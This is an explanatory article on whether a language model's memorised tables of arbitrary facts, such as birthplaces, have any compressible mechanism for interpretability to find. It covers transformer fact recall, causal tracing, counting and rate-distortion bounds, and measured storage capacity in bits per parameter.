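# Why large tables of arbitrary facts may have no compressible mechanism to interpret

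## How a language model recalls a fact, and the argument at issue

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. In training on this task, the network learns many facts. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", even a fairly small model ranks "basketball" first. It has no database to consult, so the fact must be stored somewhere in its weights, or parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain, from those numbers and the intermediate values they produce, how a network arrives at its output. Researchers have fully explained a few small networks. They have had less success with fact recall, and some suspect that the difficulty comes from the facts themselves rather than the tools. No rule determines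 where a person was born, so a long list of people and birthplaces may have no description much shorter than the list. In that case, the weights that store it may contain no simpler mechanism to find.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The prompt about Jordan becomes "Michael", "Jordan", "plays", "the", "sport", "of". The model then looks up each token's vector in a table of embeddings, so "Jordan" gets the same vector whether the text is about the player or the country.

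From there on, each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds two things to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

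Attention is the only part that moves information between positions, and it moves it in one direction: a position can draw on earlier ones but never on later ones. Each attention layer consists of several heads. A head scores the available positions for relevance and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\big(W_I(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big),$$

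so one matrix, $W_I$, maps the vector to a longer one, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ suppresses the entries that come out negative, and a second matrix, $W_F$, maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised account of how these parts process Jordan's name. At "Michael", the model has only a common first name. At "Jordan", an attention head copies in the information that the previous token was "Michael". The first matrix of an MLP layer then detects the combination of the two names, and the nonlinearity removes weak and accidental matches. The layer's second matrix adds vectors that represent playing basketball and the Chicago Bulls. A later attention head carries these vectors to the end of the prompt, where they raise the probability of "basketball".

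The layer needs the nonlinearity to respond to the combination of first name and surname. Suppose it instead scored "plays basketball" by adding one number for the first name to another for the surname. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan would then have the same combined score as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, so if both real players scored high, at least one of the swapped names would too.

Experiments on real models broadly support this outline. Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 got right, and as many for the larger GPT-J, and blocked the final position from attending to the subject's name. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt cut it by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, so the relation ("plays the sport of") reaches the final position before the subject does.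 By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 vocabulary items that best matched the vector at the subject's last token were words found in Wikipedia passages about that subject. The early MLP layers added most of this information. An attention head then extracted the answer in roughly 70% of cases, and the model recalled the other facts some other way.

The readout is also less selective than the simple account suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Some of its attention heads attend to the subject and raise the score for "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores for many sports, whoever the athlete is. The right answer gets the highest score because these contributions add up on it.

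### Features, probes and circuits

Neurons are seldom easy to interpret, so researchers mostly work with features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually hypothesize that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors, so that the further the residual stream extends along the "plays basketball" direction, the more strongly the model represents that property. To look for such a direction, they fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers zero out or otherwise disable a component and measure how the output changes, which is called ablation. The GPT-2 experiments did this by blocking attention.

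A space of $N$ dimensions has room for only $N$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model needs features for an enormous number of people, places and properties. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the leading explanation of how they fit, superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. For any fixed amount of permitted overlap, the number of available directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, since activating one feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of others, but this is tolerable as long as only a few features matter at a time. Under superposition, a researcher may find that one neuron helps represent dozens or hundreds of unrelated features.

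A circuit is an explanation built from such features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes the goal as decomposing the network's algorithm into a graph in which every node is a simple operation and everything that passes between nodes has a meaning in terms of the problem. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, introduced a way to draw such graphs for single prompts. The method replaces the MLP layers with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them, so the graph describes how the replacement reaches the answer. This leaves open how the original MLP weights reach it, and those are the weights of most interest for fact recall.

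### How researchers came to place facts in the MLP layers

The MLP layers attracted attention mainly because of their size. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that these layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and proposed reading each layer as a memory. Each neuron has a key, a row of the first matrix that determines which inputs activate it, and a value, a row of the second matrix that the layer adds to its output in proportion to the neuron's activation. The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the 25 text fragments that most activated each one. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as fragments about the military that end in "base" or "bases", though such patterns are not yet facts. A typical input also activated hundreds of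 neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual facts in BERT, an earlier language model that fills in blanks. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the right answer and kept the neurons that recurred across different phrasings of the same fact. Three neurons remained for the fact that the footballer Cao Yunding was born in Shanghai. The average was about four per fact, but this is weak evidence about storage because the team had tuned its threshold to leave between two and five. The team learned more by changing the neurons' activations. Doubling the activation of a fact's neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 31% on average, and setting them to zero lowered it by 29%, so most of the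 probability remained without them.

The best-known evidence comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, which spoils the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run, to measure how much of the answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that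 MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and output stored properties of it.

These tests covered only a few older models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated them on more models and found the same pattern in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. The evidence for this exception is mixed. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, but disrupting them by Meng's method had almost no effect, and only a blunter ablation that zeroed their output supported the restoration result. "Facts are in the MLP layers" is therefore a fair summary for several model families, but it may not hold for transformers in general.

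### A task with a rule and a table without one

Researchers can know roughly where a computation happens without knowing how it works. They do have a full explanation of how a one-layer transformer performs addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The complete table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and they trained the network on 30% of them. It first memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right.

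The algorithm inside turned out to be rotation around a circle. The embeddings turn each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ takes five particular values. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs by the rule for the cosine of a sum of angles. With $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, the rule is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

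and the sine has a counterpart. The output matrices then score every candidate answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. At the correct $c$ every term equals 1, and elsewhere the waves partly cancel. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, performance fell to chance; when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Every intermediate quantity here has a meaning (an angle, a sum of angles), and together they replace thousands of entries with a few lines of mathematics.

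Later work complicated this picture but did not overturn it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changes in training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same task. Multiplication at first seemed harder to interpret because analyses found no small set of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of coordinates. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime amounts to adding their logarithms, and the paper reports that in coordinates based on those logarithms, the network's algorithm is again sparse and readable. A network can therefore look disorderly even when it has a mechanism that other coordinates would reveal.

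If we replace the sums with 12,769 people and their birthplaces and train a network on 30% of them, more training will not help it with the other 70%. A name can hint at a person's country, but otherwise the network can only guess the most common cities. There is no circle to discover, and there are no coordinates in which one person's birthplace follows from the others'.

### The argument

The argument against finding a mechanism generalises from this contrast. Its core comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which only partly succeeded in reverse-engineering how one model looks up athletes' sports. The argument has four premises once its assumptions about resource use and storage are made explicit.

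1. Some tables are arbitrary: knowing some of the entries does not help anyone guess the others, beyond the base rates of the answers. Such a table is incompressible, meaning that it has no description substantially shorter than the list of its entries.

2. A trained model that reproduces an arbitrary table must pay for every entry in its weights. No rule lets one entry share its cost with the next, so the bill, which researchers express in bits per parameter, grows with the table.

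3. A mechanism needs meaningful intermediate steps, and an arbitrary table supplies none. A property that many keys shared and that helped to predict their values would amount to a rule, and the table has no rules.

4. Efficient storage is distributed. Each fact depends on many weights and each weight serves many facts, so a researcher cannot even read off single entries by finding the weights that hold, say, Michael Jordan's sport.

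The researcher can therefore write out a table showing the output for each input, but no shorter or more meaningful account of the lookup exists.

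## What makes a table of facts arbitrary, and what makes it incompressible

The first premise of the argument conflates arbitrariness with incompressibility. A table is arbitrary if a learner can't predict unseen entries from the ones it has seen. It is incompressible if no description much shorter than the table exists, even one that nobody could find. An incompressible table is always arbitrary, but some arbitrary tables have very short descriptions, and many real tables of facts have a partial pattern.

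### Arbitrary facts

Google DeepMind describes learning an arbitrary table as pure memorisation. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers, for example, does little to help a model learn which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition, in which each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed set of equally likely responses and independently of the answers to other prompts. Birthdays come close to this. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

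People's birthdays are independent of one another, so a model can only guess at the ones missing from its training data. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the data gives an estimate of how much is missing. Kalai and colleagues prove that this share is also roughly a lower limit on the error rate of a model that has only learned to predict text and whose probabilities match actual frequencies. If 20% of the birthday facts occur once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these facts with systematic ones, whose truth follows from underlying rules. Sums modulo 113 are systematic in this sense.

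### The counting bound

How much memory an arbitrary table requires follows from counting. Suppose a model has $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each. Its weights have $2^{bW}$ possible settings, so a fixed architecture has at most $2^{bW}$ possible behaviours. There are $V^K$ different tables that assign one of $V$ values to each of $K$ keys. An architecture that can store any of them needs at least one setting for each, so

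$$2^{bW} \ge V^K, \qquad\text{or}\qquad bW \ge K\log_2 V.$$

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit for any class of models. If the number of bits per parameter is constant, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to $K \log V$.

Suppose a table lists the birthplaces of one million people, each equally likely to come from any of 200 cities. Each birthplace takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.64$ bits to store, so the whole table takes 7.64 million bits, a little under a megabyte. At 16 bits per parameter, that requires at least 478,000 parameters. Trained models need several times more because they store far fewer than 16 bits in each.

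The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to represent every possible table. A particular table may have a much shorter description. If all million people come from Paris, one sentence describes the whole table. The standard measure for a single object is its Kolmogorov complexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and halts. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

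We can again show by counting that tables like the one about Paris are extremely rare. The definition uses programs that mark their own end, and at most $2^L$ of those are $L$ bits or shorter. There are about $2^{7{,}643{,}856}$ birthplace tables, far more than there are short programs to describe them. Fewer than 1 table in 1,000 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the full list, and fewer than 1 in $2^{76{,}000}$ has one that is 1% shorter, a saving of about 76,000 bits.

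An incompressible table must be arbitrary, because a short program that predicted its entries better than chance could be used to compress it. Suppose such a program read some of the entries and then gave each remaining person's true city a probability of 2%, where blind guessing gives 0.5%. An efficient code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$, so the program would save two bits for each person it predicted. Over hundreds of thousands of people, the savings would far exceed the length of the program.

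### Why the names cost nothing

The bound covers the birthplaces but not the names, because the user supplies the name in the prompt and the model only has to supply the birthplace. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, call this convention free addressing and point out that it favours the model. A model that has to recognise which people are in its table must also store information about their names. If the million names come from a billion possible ones, recording which million they are takes about 11.4 million bits, more than the birthplaces take.

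Recognizing true items takes less memory if some mistakes are allowed. Guo and Li (2026) show in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that when true items are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones, accepting every true item and wrongly accepting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the false ones takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per true item, or 6.6 bits at an error rate of 1%. They also prove that when memory is limited, the best policy under the usual training loss is to be confident about every true item and equally confident about some false ones. This gives a lower loss than forgetting some items or being mildly unsure about all of them. A model that stores birthplaces efficiently may therefore give confident answers about people who were never in its table.

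### A short rule that no learner could find

Suppose a program, rather than chance, assigns the birthplaces. It combines each name with a secret 256-bit key and runs the result through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random. It then divides that number by 200 and uses the remainder to select the city. Given the names, anyone with the program and the key can reproduce all million entries, and the program and key together take up a few thousand bytes at most. Yet as long as the hash function is secure, a learner who sees half the entries will do no better than chance on the other half.

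This relies on a standard assumption of cryptography. Finzi and colleagues describe pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short seed into a long output that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Equivalently, no efficient method can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin flip. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. Their output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but as *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) points out, an observer with limited computing power would never discover this. The secret key matters because if the table came from a public hash function without a key, a researcher who suspected this could hash a few names and compare the results.

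So a table can be arbitrary to every realistic learner and still be compressible, which makes the first premise false as it stands. The argument can survive if the premise claims only that no learner with realistic computing power can find a shorter description. A network trained on the hashed table could not find the rule, so it would have to memorise the entries at the full 7.64 bits each, and its weights would be no easier to explain than if the cities were random. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that fits this version of the premise. Their time-bounded entropy measures the part of the data that stays unpredictable to an observer with limited computation, as opposed to the structure that such an observer can learn. Hashes and randomly generated passwords consist almost entirely of the unpredictable part.

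Another difficulty with real facts is that nobody can certify that a given table is incompressible. Finding a shorter description shows that a table is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. No program can settle the question either, because no program computes Kolmogorov complexity for every input. If one did, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

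For this reason, experimenters often invent their facts and assign the values at random. If the values are truly random, the counting argument shows that the table almost certainly has no short description. In practice, a computer usually draws them from a pseudorandom generator, so the table can be described briefly by the generator and its seed. As with the hashed birthplaces, no training run will find this rule.

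### Facts with some pattern

Real birthplaces are less random than the example, partly because cities differ in size. Suppose the largest of the 200 cities has twice as many births as the second, three times as many as the third, and so on. The average number of bits needed per person is then the entropy of the distribution, $\sum_v p(v)\log_2(1/p(v))$, which is about 6.0 instead of 7.64, a reduction of about a fifth. The table is still arbitrary, because knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's beyond the base rates. A fair test of incompressibility therefore compares a description with a list that already uses short codes for common cities.

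Names can also hint at origin. The measure of what remains after such hints is conditional entropy,

$$H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where $Y$ is the value and $X$ is whatever clue the model can use without having stored the entry. If the 200 equally likely cities lie in 20 countries with ten cities each, and every name reveals the country, the cost falls from 7.64 bits to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$. Those 3.32 bits per person are the arbitrary residue, which no rule based on names can reduce. The clue must be a general one like the style of the name, since the person's full identity would fix the answer and leave no entropy at all.

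*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests how many obscure facts a model has stored. Li defines incompressible knowledge as facts whose value nobody can derive, compute or infer from other known facts or from regularities in language, and leaves out questions that a rule can answer. General knowledge still narrows the possible answers. For example, a founding year probably falls between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 9 bits to store.

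If each employer has a single office, a person's employer determines the city where they work, so a model can store one city per employer instead of one per person. For a million people with 1,000 employers, the working cities then add about 7,600 bits instead of 7.64 million. Wang and colleagues tested this effect by training adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an existing language model, on invented facts with ten possible answers. The models got 45% of 8,192 questions wrong when every answer was independent, but only 9% wrong when every ten questions depended on one underlying fact, which left 820 independent answers.

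Google DeepMind calls the mixed case "memorisation with rules of thumb". In one version, a rule works for most entries and the rest are exceptions. English plurals usually add an "s", but a speaker has to memorise "children". In another, two facts about the same item are correlated. Suppose each item is red or blue and also a cross or a circle, with both splits even. Storing colour and shape separately takes two bits per item. If 95% of the blue items are circles and 95% of the red ones are crosses, storing them together takes about 1.29. The team chose to study athletes' sports because the task seemed close to pure memorisation, but it isn't entirely, since a probe given only the last token of a name predicted the sport better than an uninformed guess. A researcher can reasonably look for a mechanism behind a task's rules of thumb, and the argument against finding one applies only to the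 exceptions.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, turn this division into an equation. They measure the information that a model's weights $M$ carry about its training data $S$, and split it into three parts:

$$I(M;S) = I(M;\Theta) + I(M;B \mid \Theta) + I(M;T \mid Z).$$

The first term is information about the rules, $\Theta$. The middle term is the information about the basic facts $B$ that remains once the rules are given, so it measures how much arbitrary information the model has stored. The last term is information about which of all the true facts, $Z$, happened to be in the training selection $T$, and it is useless for answering questions. When the total is limited, storing more about the rules leaves less room for the facts, and vice versa. Xu and colleagues saw signs of this in small transformers trained on an artificial web of relations, with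 rules such as "a father's mother is a grandmother". With the model size and the number of training facts fixed, adding more rules made the models accept more false basic facts.

### When a model answers without recalling

A model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored the writer's birthplace or only be responding to a Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,209 facts in a standard collection that GPT-2 XL gets right. Earlier studies had used these facts to locate where the MLP layers store facts. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on a heuristic, such as the look of a name or a word shared by the question and the answer. They also found 365 facts about subjects with so few Wikipedia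 readers that the model had probably not memorised them.

To separate the cases, the team built new sets of prompts. For heuristics, it used invented subjects, which no model can have memorised, and kept answers that ranked among the model's top three for at least five phrasings of the question. For example, GPT-2 XL consistently made the invented Serok Nuvrome a citizen of Ukraine. For exact recall, the team used well-known subjects and kept correct answers that were equally stable, then removed any that the model could have guessed from a name or the wording of the prompt. It classed answers that appeared for only one phrasing as guesswork.

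Causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores one internal vector at a time, gave different results for each kind. Exact recall depended clearly on the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, as earlier work had found. Heuristics had no single decisive position, and guesses depended on late layers at the end of the prompt. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds in equal parts, the average still looked like exact recall, although two thirds of the prompts were heuristics or guesses. The same patterns appeared in two Llama 2 models. The count of 510 is approximate because the filters miss some shortcuts and do not establish whether the model used the ones they find. Still, a study of "fact recall" that selects prompts only by whether the answer is correct can easily mix stored facts with rules of thumb, which need different explanations.

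### Storing a table approximately

The counting bound assumes perfect recall. A model with too little memory can still store an approximate version of the table, and rate-distortion theory gives the best accuracy it could reach. Wang and colleagues apply this theory to random facts. If a model may get a fraction $D$ of the answers wrong, the minimum number of bits per fact is

$$R(D) = \log_2 V - h(D) - D\log_2(V-1),$$

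where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. The first term is the full price. The other two are savings, because many different tables are now close enough to share one stored version. The term $h(D)$ comes from the freedom to let the errors fall on any of the entries, and the last term comes from the freedom to have any of the $V-1$ wrong values there.

With 4 bits per fact for the 200 equally likely cities, the formula gives an error rate of about 35%, so the best possible accuracy is about 65%. A simpler plan is to store as many birthplaces as possible exactly and guess the rest. Four bits is 52% of what storing a birthplace exactly requires, so this plan gets about 53% right, including lucky guesses. It does worse because it fixes in advance which entries will be correct. The optimal code avoids this restriction, which saves about 0.94 bits per fact at this error rate. A code can approach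 the 65% limit only by encoding many facts together.

The second premise therefore applies only when a model must recall every entry perfectly, which requires storing each one in full. Otherwise, the model can use less storage for the whole table and get some of it wrong.

Trained networks can fall well short of this ideal. Wang and colleagues attached adapters of different sizes to the language model Qwen3-8B and trained them to give a random digit for each invented name. Larger adapters coped with more facts, as the theory predicts. When trained on 2,048 facts, the smallest adapter got 12% wrong and about 1,800 right. When trained on 28,672 facts, it got 88% wrong. Random guessing gets 90% wrong, so the adapter gave only about 460 more correct answers than chance. An ideal learner could have stored the same 1,800 facts and guessed the rest. A shortage of bits cannot explain a drop this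 large, but interference between the facts during training might.

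## What it costs a model to store arbitrary facts

The second premise of the argument is that every entry in an arbitrary table takes up storage capacity in a model's weights. The counting bound gives the minimum capacity required, but a trained network might use much more, and the amount might vary with the architecture, the training or the kind of fact. To measure it, researchers train models on randomly generated data and find how much a model of a given size can store.

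### Invented biographies

The best-known figure, two bits per parameter, comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people, described them in sentences such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ", and trained small GPT-2-style models on nothing else. A computer picked each person's attributes at random:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
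|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date (12 months × 28 days × 200 years) | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Working city | fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The names cost extra. With a million people and 160 million possible names, they add $\log_2 160 \approx 7.3$ bits per person.

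Allen-Zhu and Li computed how much of this a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the true names and attributes. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the capacity ratio is

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names and $S_0 \approx 2^{47.6}$ the number of possible sets of attributes. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average of $-\ln(\text{probability})$ for a person's name and for their attributes. A model that is certain of every attribute and right has $p_2 = 0$ and gets credit for all 47.6 bits. A model that guesses blindly has $p_2 = \ln S_0$ and gets none. The other words in the sentences earn no credit.

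When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wordings, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most a little over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models recalled nearly everything as long as the dataset contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. A million biographies, or about 55 million bits, therefore need a model with about 30 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li also varied the number of attributes, the length of the values and the number of possible values, and the peak stayed at 2 or above. The number of parameters needed grows in proportion to the information in the table, as the premise predicts.

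The models could also use these facts outside the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. Most models answered about as accurately as they completed the original biographies. Only those at the capacity limit did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2.

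When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, capacity fell by half, to about 1 bit per parameter. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses this 100-exposure test to compare newer architectures. Other training text can reduce capacity much further. When seven eighths of the text described 100 million other people, each too rarely for the model to learn, capacity for the useful biographies, still seen 100 times each, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of each useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A model trained on the open web may therefore store rare facts at well under 1 bit per parameter.

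Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the finished weights. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on capacity, so at least half of the bits in each weight were not needed to store the facts. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, though a model trained at low precision from the start might do better.

They also trained transformers with no MLP layers. At 1,000 exposures, these models stored nearly as much per parameter as ordinary ones, so attention layers can store facts too. The experiments that located facts in the MLP layers of GPT models show where those models store them, but not that facts must be stored there. MLP layers do seem to learn facts faster, since at 100 exposures ordinary models stored more than 1.5 times as much per parameter as those without MLP layers.

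### Random strings and random labels

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings instead of sentences. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. They measured memorisation as how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the trained model than without it. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings.

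Morris and colleagues estimate that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter overall. Measured capacity averaged roughly 3.5 bits per parameter across models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. They describe these measurements as lower bounds because training does not always find the best weights.

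They then repeated the experiment with real text, where models can also learn general patterns. Predictions on unseen text started to improve only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. The team suggests this may be because a model that can no longer memorise each passage separately has to share information between them. Random strings have no patterns in common, so a model that reaches its capacity leaves the rest unlearned.

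*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. The models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and learned to match random four-token inputs to random labels. There were 115 possible labels, so each label carried 6.8 bits of information. Stored information again grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why the figures range from 0.785 to 3.6:

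- **Training length.** Morris and colleagues trained every model for a million steps, while Allen-Zhu and Li used 140,000 to 175,000 for their smaller datasets. Too little training clearly lowers the result. On a dataset of eight million strings, which a model saw only about 250 times each, Morris and colleagues measured little more than half of the usual capacity.
- **Training settings.** Song and Ye chose settings for studying how networks generalise, and some of these discourage memorisation. They randomly switched off a fifth of certain activations during training and shrank the weights at least 50 times as strongly as Allen-Zhu and Li did in their main experiments. They also stopped a run once its loss had stalled for 100 passes through the data.
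- **What counts as stored.** Every token of a random string can earn credit, whereas a biography also contains ordinary English that the model must learn for none. Song and Ye gave credit only for the labels, and a confident wrong answer could cancel the credit for several right ones.

Varied wording probably does not explain the gap between 2 and 3.6, because capacity was slightly lower when Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed biography. None of the three teams tried to reconcile its figure with the others by changing these factors one at a time, so we do not know how much each contributes. Each figure describes what one kind of training achieved, and better training could raise it.

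The number of parameters needed depends heavily on which storage rate is used. The table of a million birthplaces, at 7.64 bits each, would take about 2.1 million parameters at the rate for random strings, 3.8 million at the rate for biographies and 9.7 million at Song and Ye's rate. The theoretical minimum with 16-bit weights is 478,000.

Filling a model close to its capacity also takes much longer. Song and Ye counted how many passes through the data a model needed to get 99% of random labels right, and fitted the curve

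$$T \approx 12.07\,e^{11.11 f},$$

where $f$ is the size of the dataset as a fraction of the model's estimated capacity. A dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. The second figure is probably too low, because the fit leaves out runs that had not finished after 5,000 passes. This may be part of the reason why Allen-Zhu and Li needed so many exposures to reach two bits per parameter.

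### More computation with the same weights

Looping, or running a model's layers several times, adds computation without adding parameters. In 2025 tests with biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, models with 1 million to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. If computation limited recall, looping should have increased that amount.

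The same researchers found that looping helped greatly on a task with rules, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23. On expressions with up to ten operations, a two-layer model got 22% right when it ran its layers once and 98% when it ran them six times. The rules are the same for every expression, so the model can reuse the same weights at each step. But looping can't supply a fact, such as a person's birthplace, that the weights don't contain.

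Looping can, however, affect how quickly a model learns facts and when it can recall them. In *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with 50 million parameters on invented biographies. A model that always ran its looped layers four times in training learned quickly, but its recall collapsed when it ran them many more times. A model trained with a varying number of passes learned more slowly but could recall facts over a wider range of passes. Such a model can recall facts only after a suitable number of passes, so a researcher cannot find them by looking at the weights without considering how the model uses them.

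Mixture-of-experts models provide the opposite test, since they do less computation than their size suggests. They replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Capacity per parameter, counting idle parameters, fell by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures, so nearly all the weights helped to store facts.

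### Obscure facts in released models

These experiments used small models and invented facts. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests whether knowledge of real facts also depends on size in models that companies have released. It has 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, about facts such as the year a little-known museum opened or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Six reference models of increasing size define the levels. A model with half a billion parameters can answer the easiest questions, and none of the six could answer the hardest.

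Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, then compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters ($R^2 = 0.910$), gaining about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Some of this pattern comes from the design, because each level has the same number of questions and the reference models grow by large factors from one level to the next. The stronger evidence is that models from 19 developers, most of which played no part in setting the levels, fall close to the same line.

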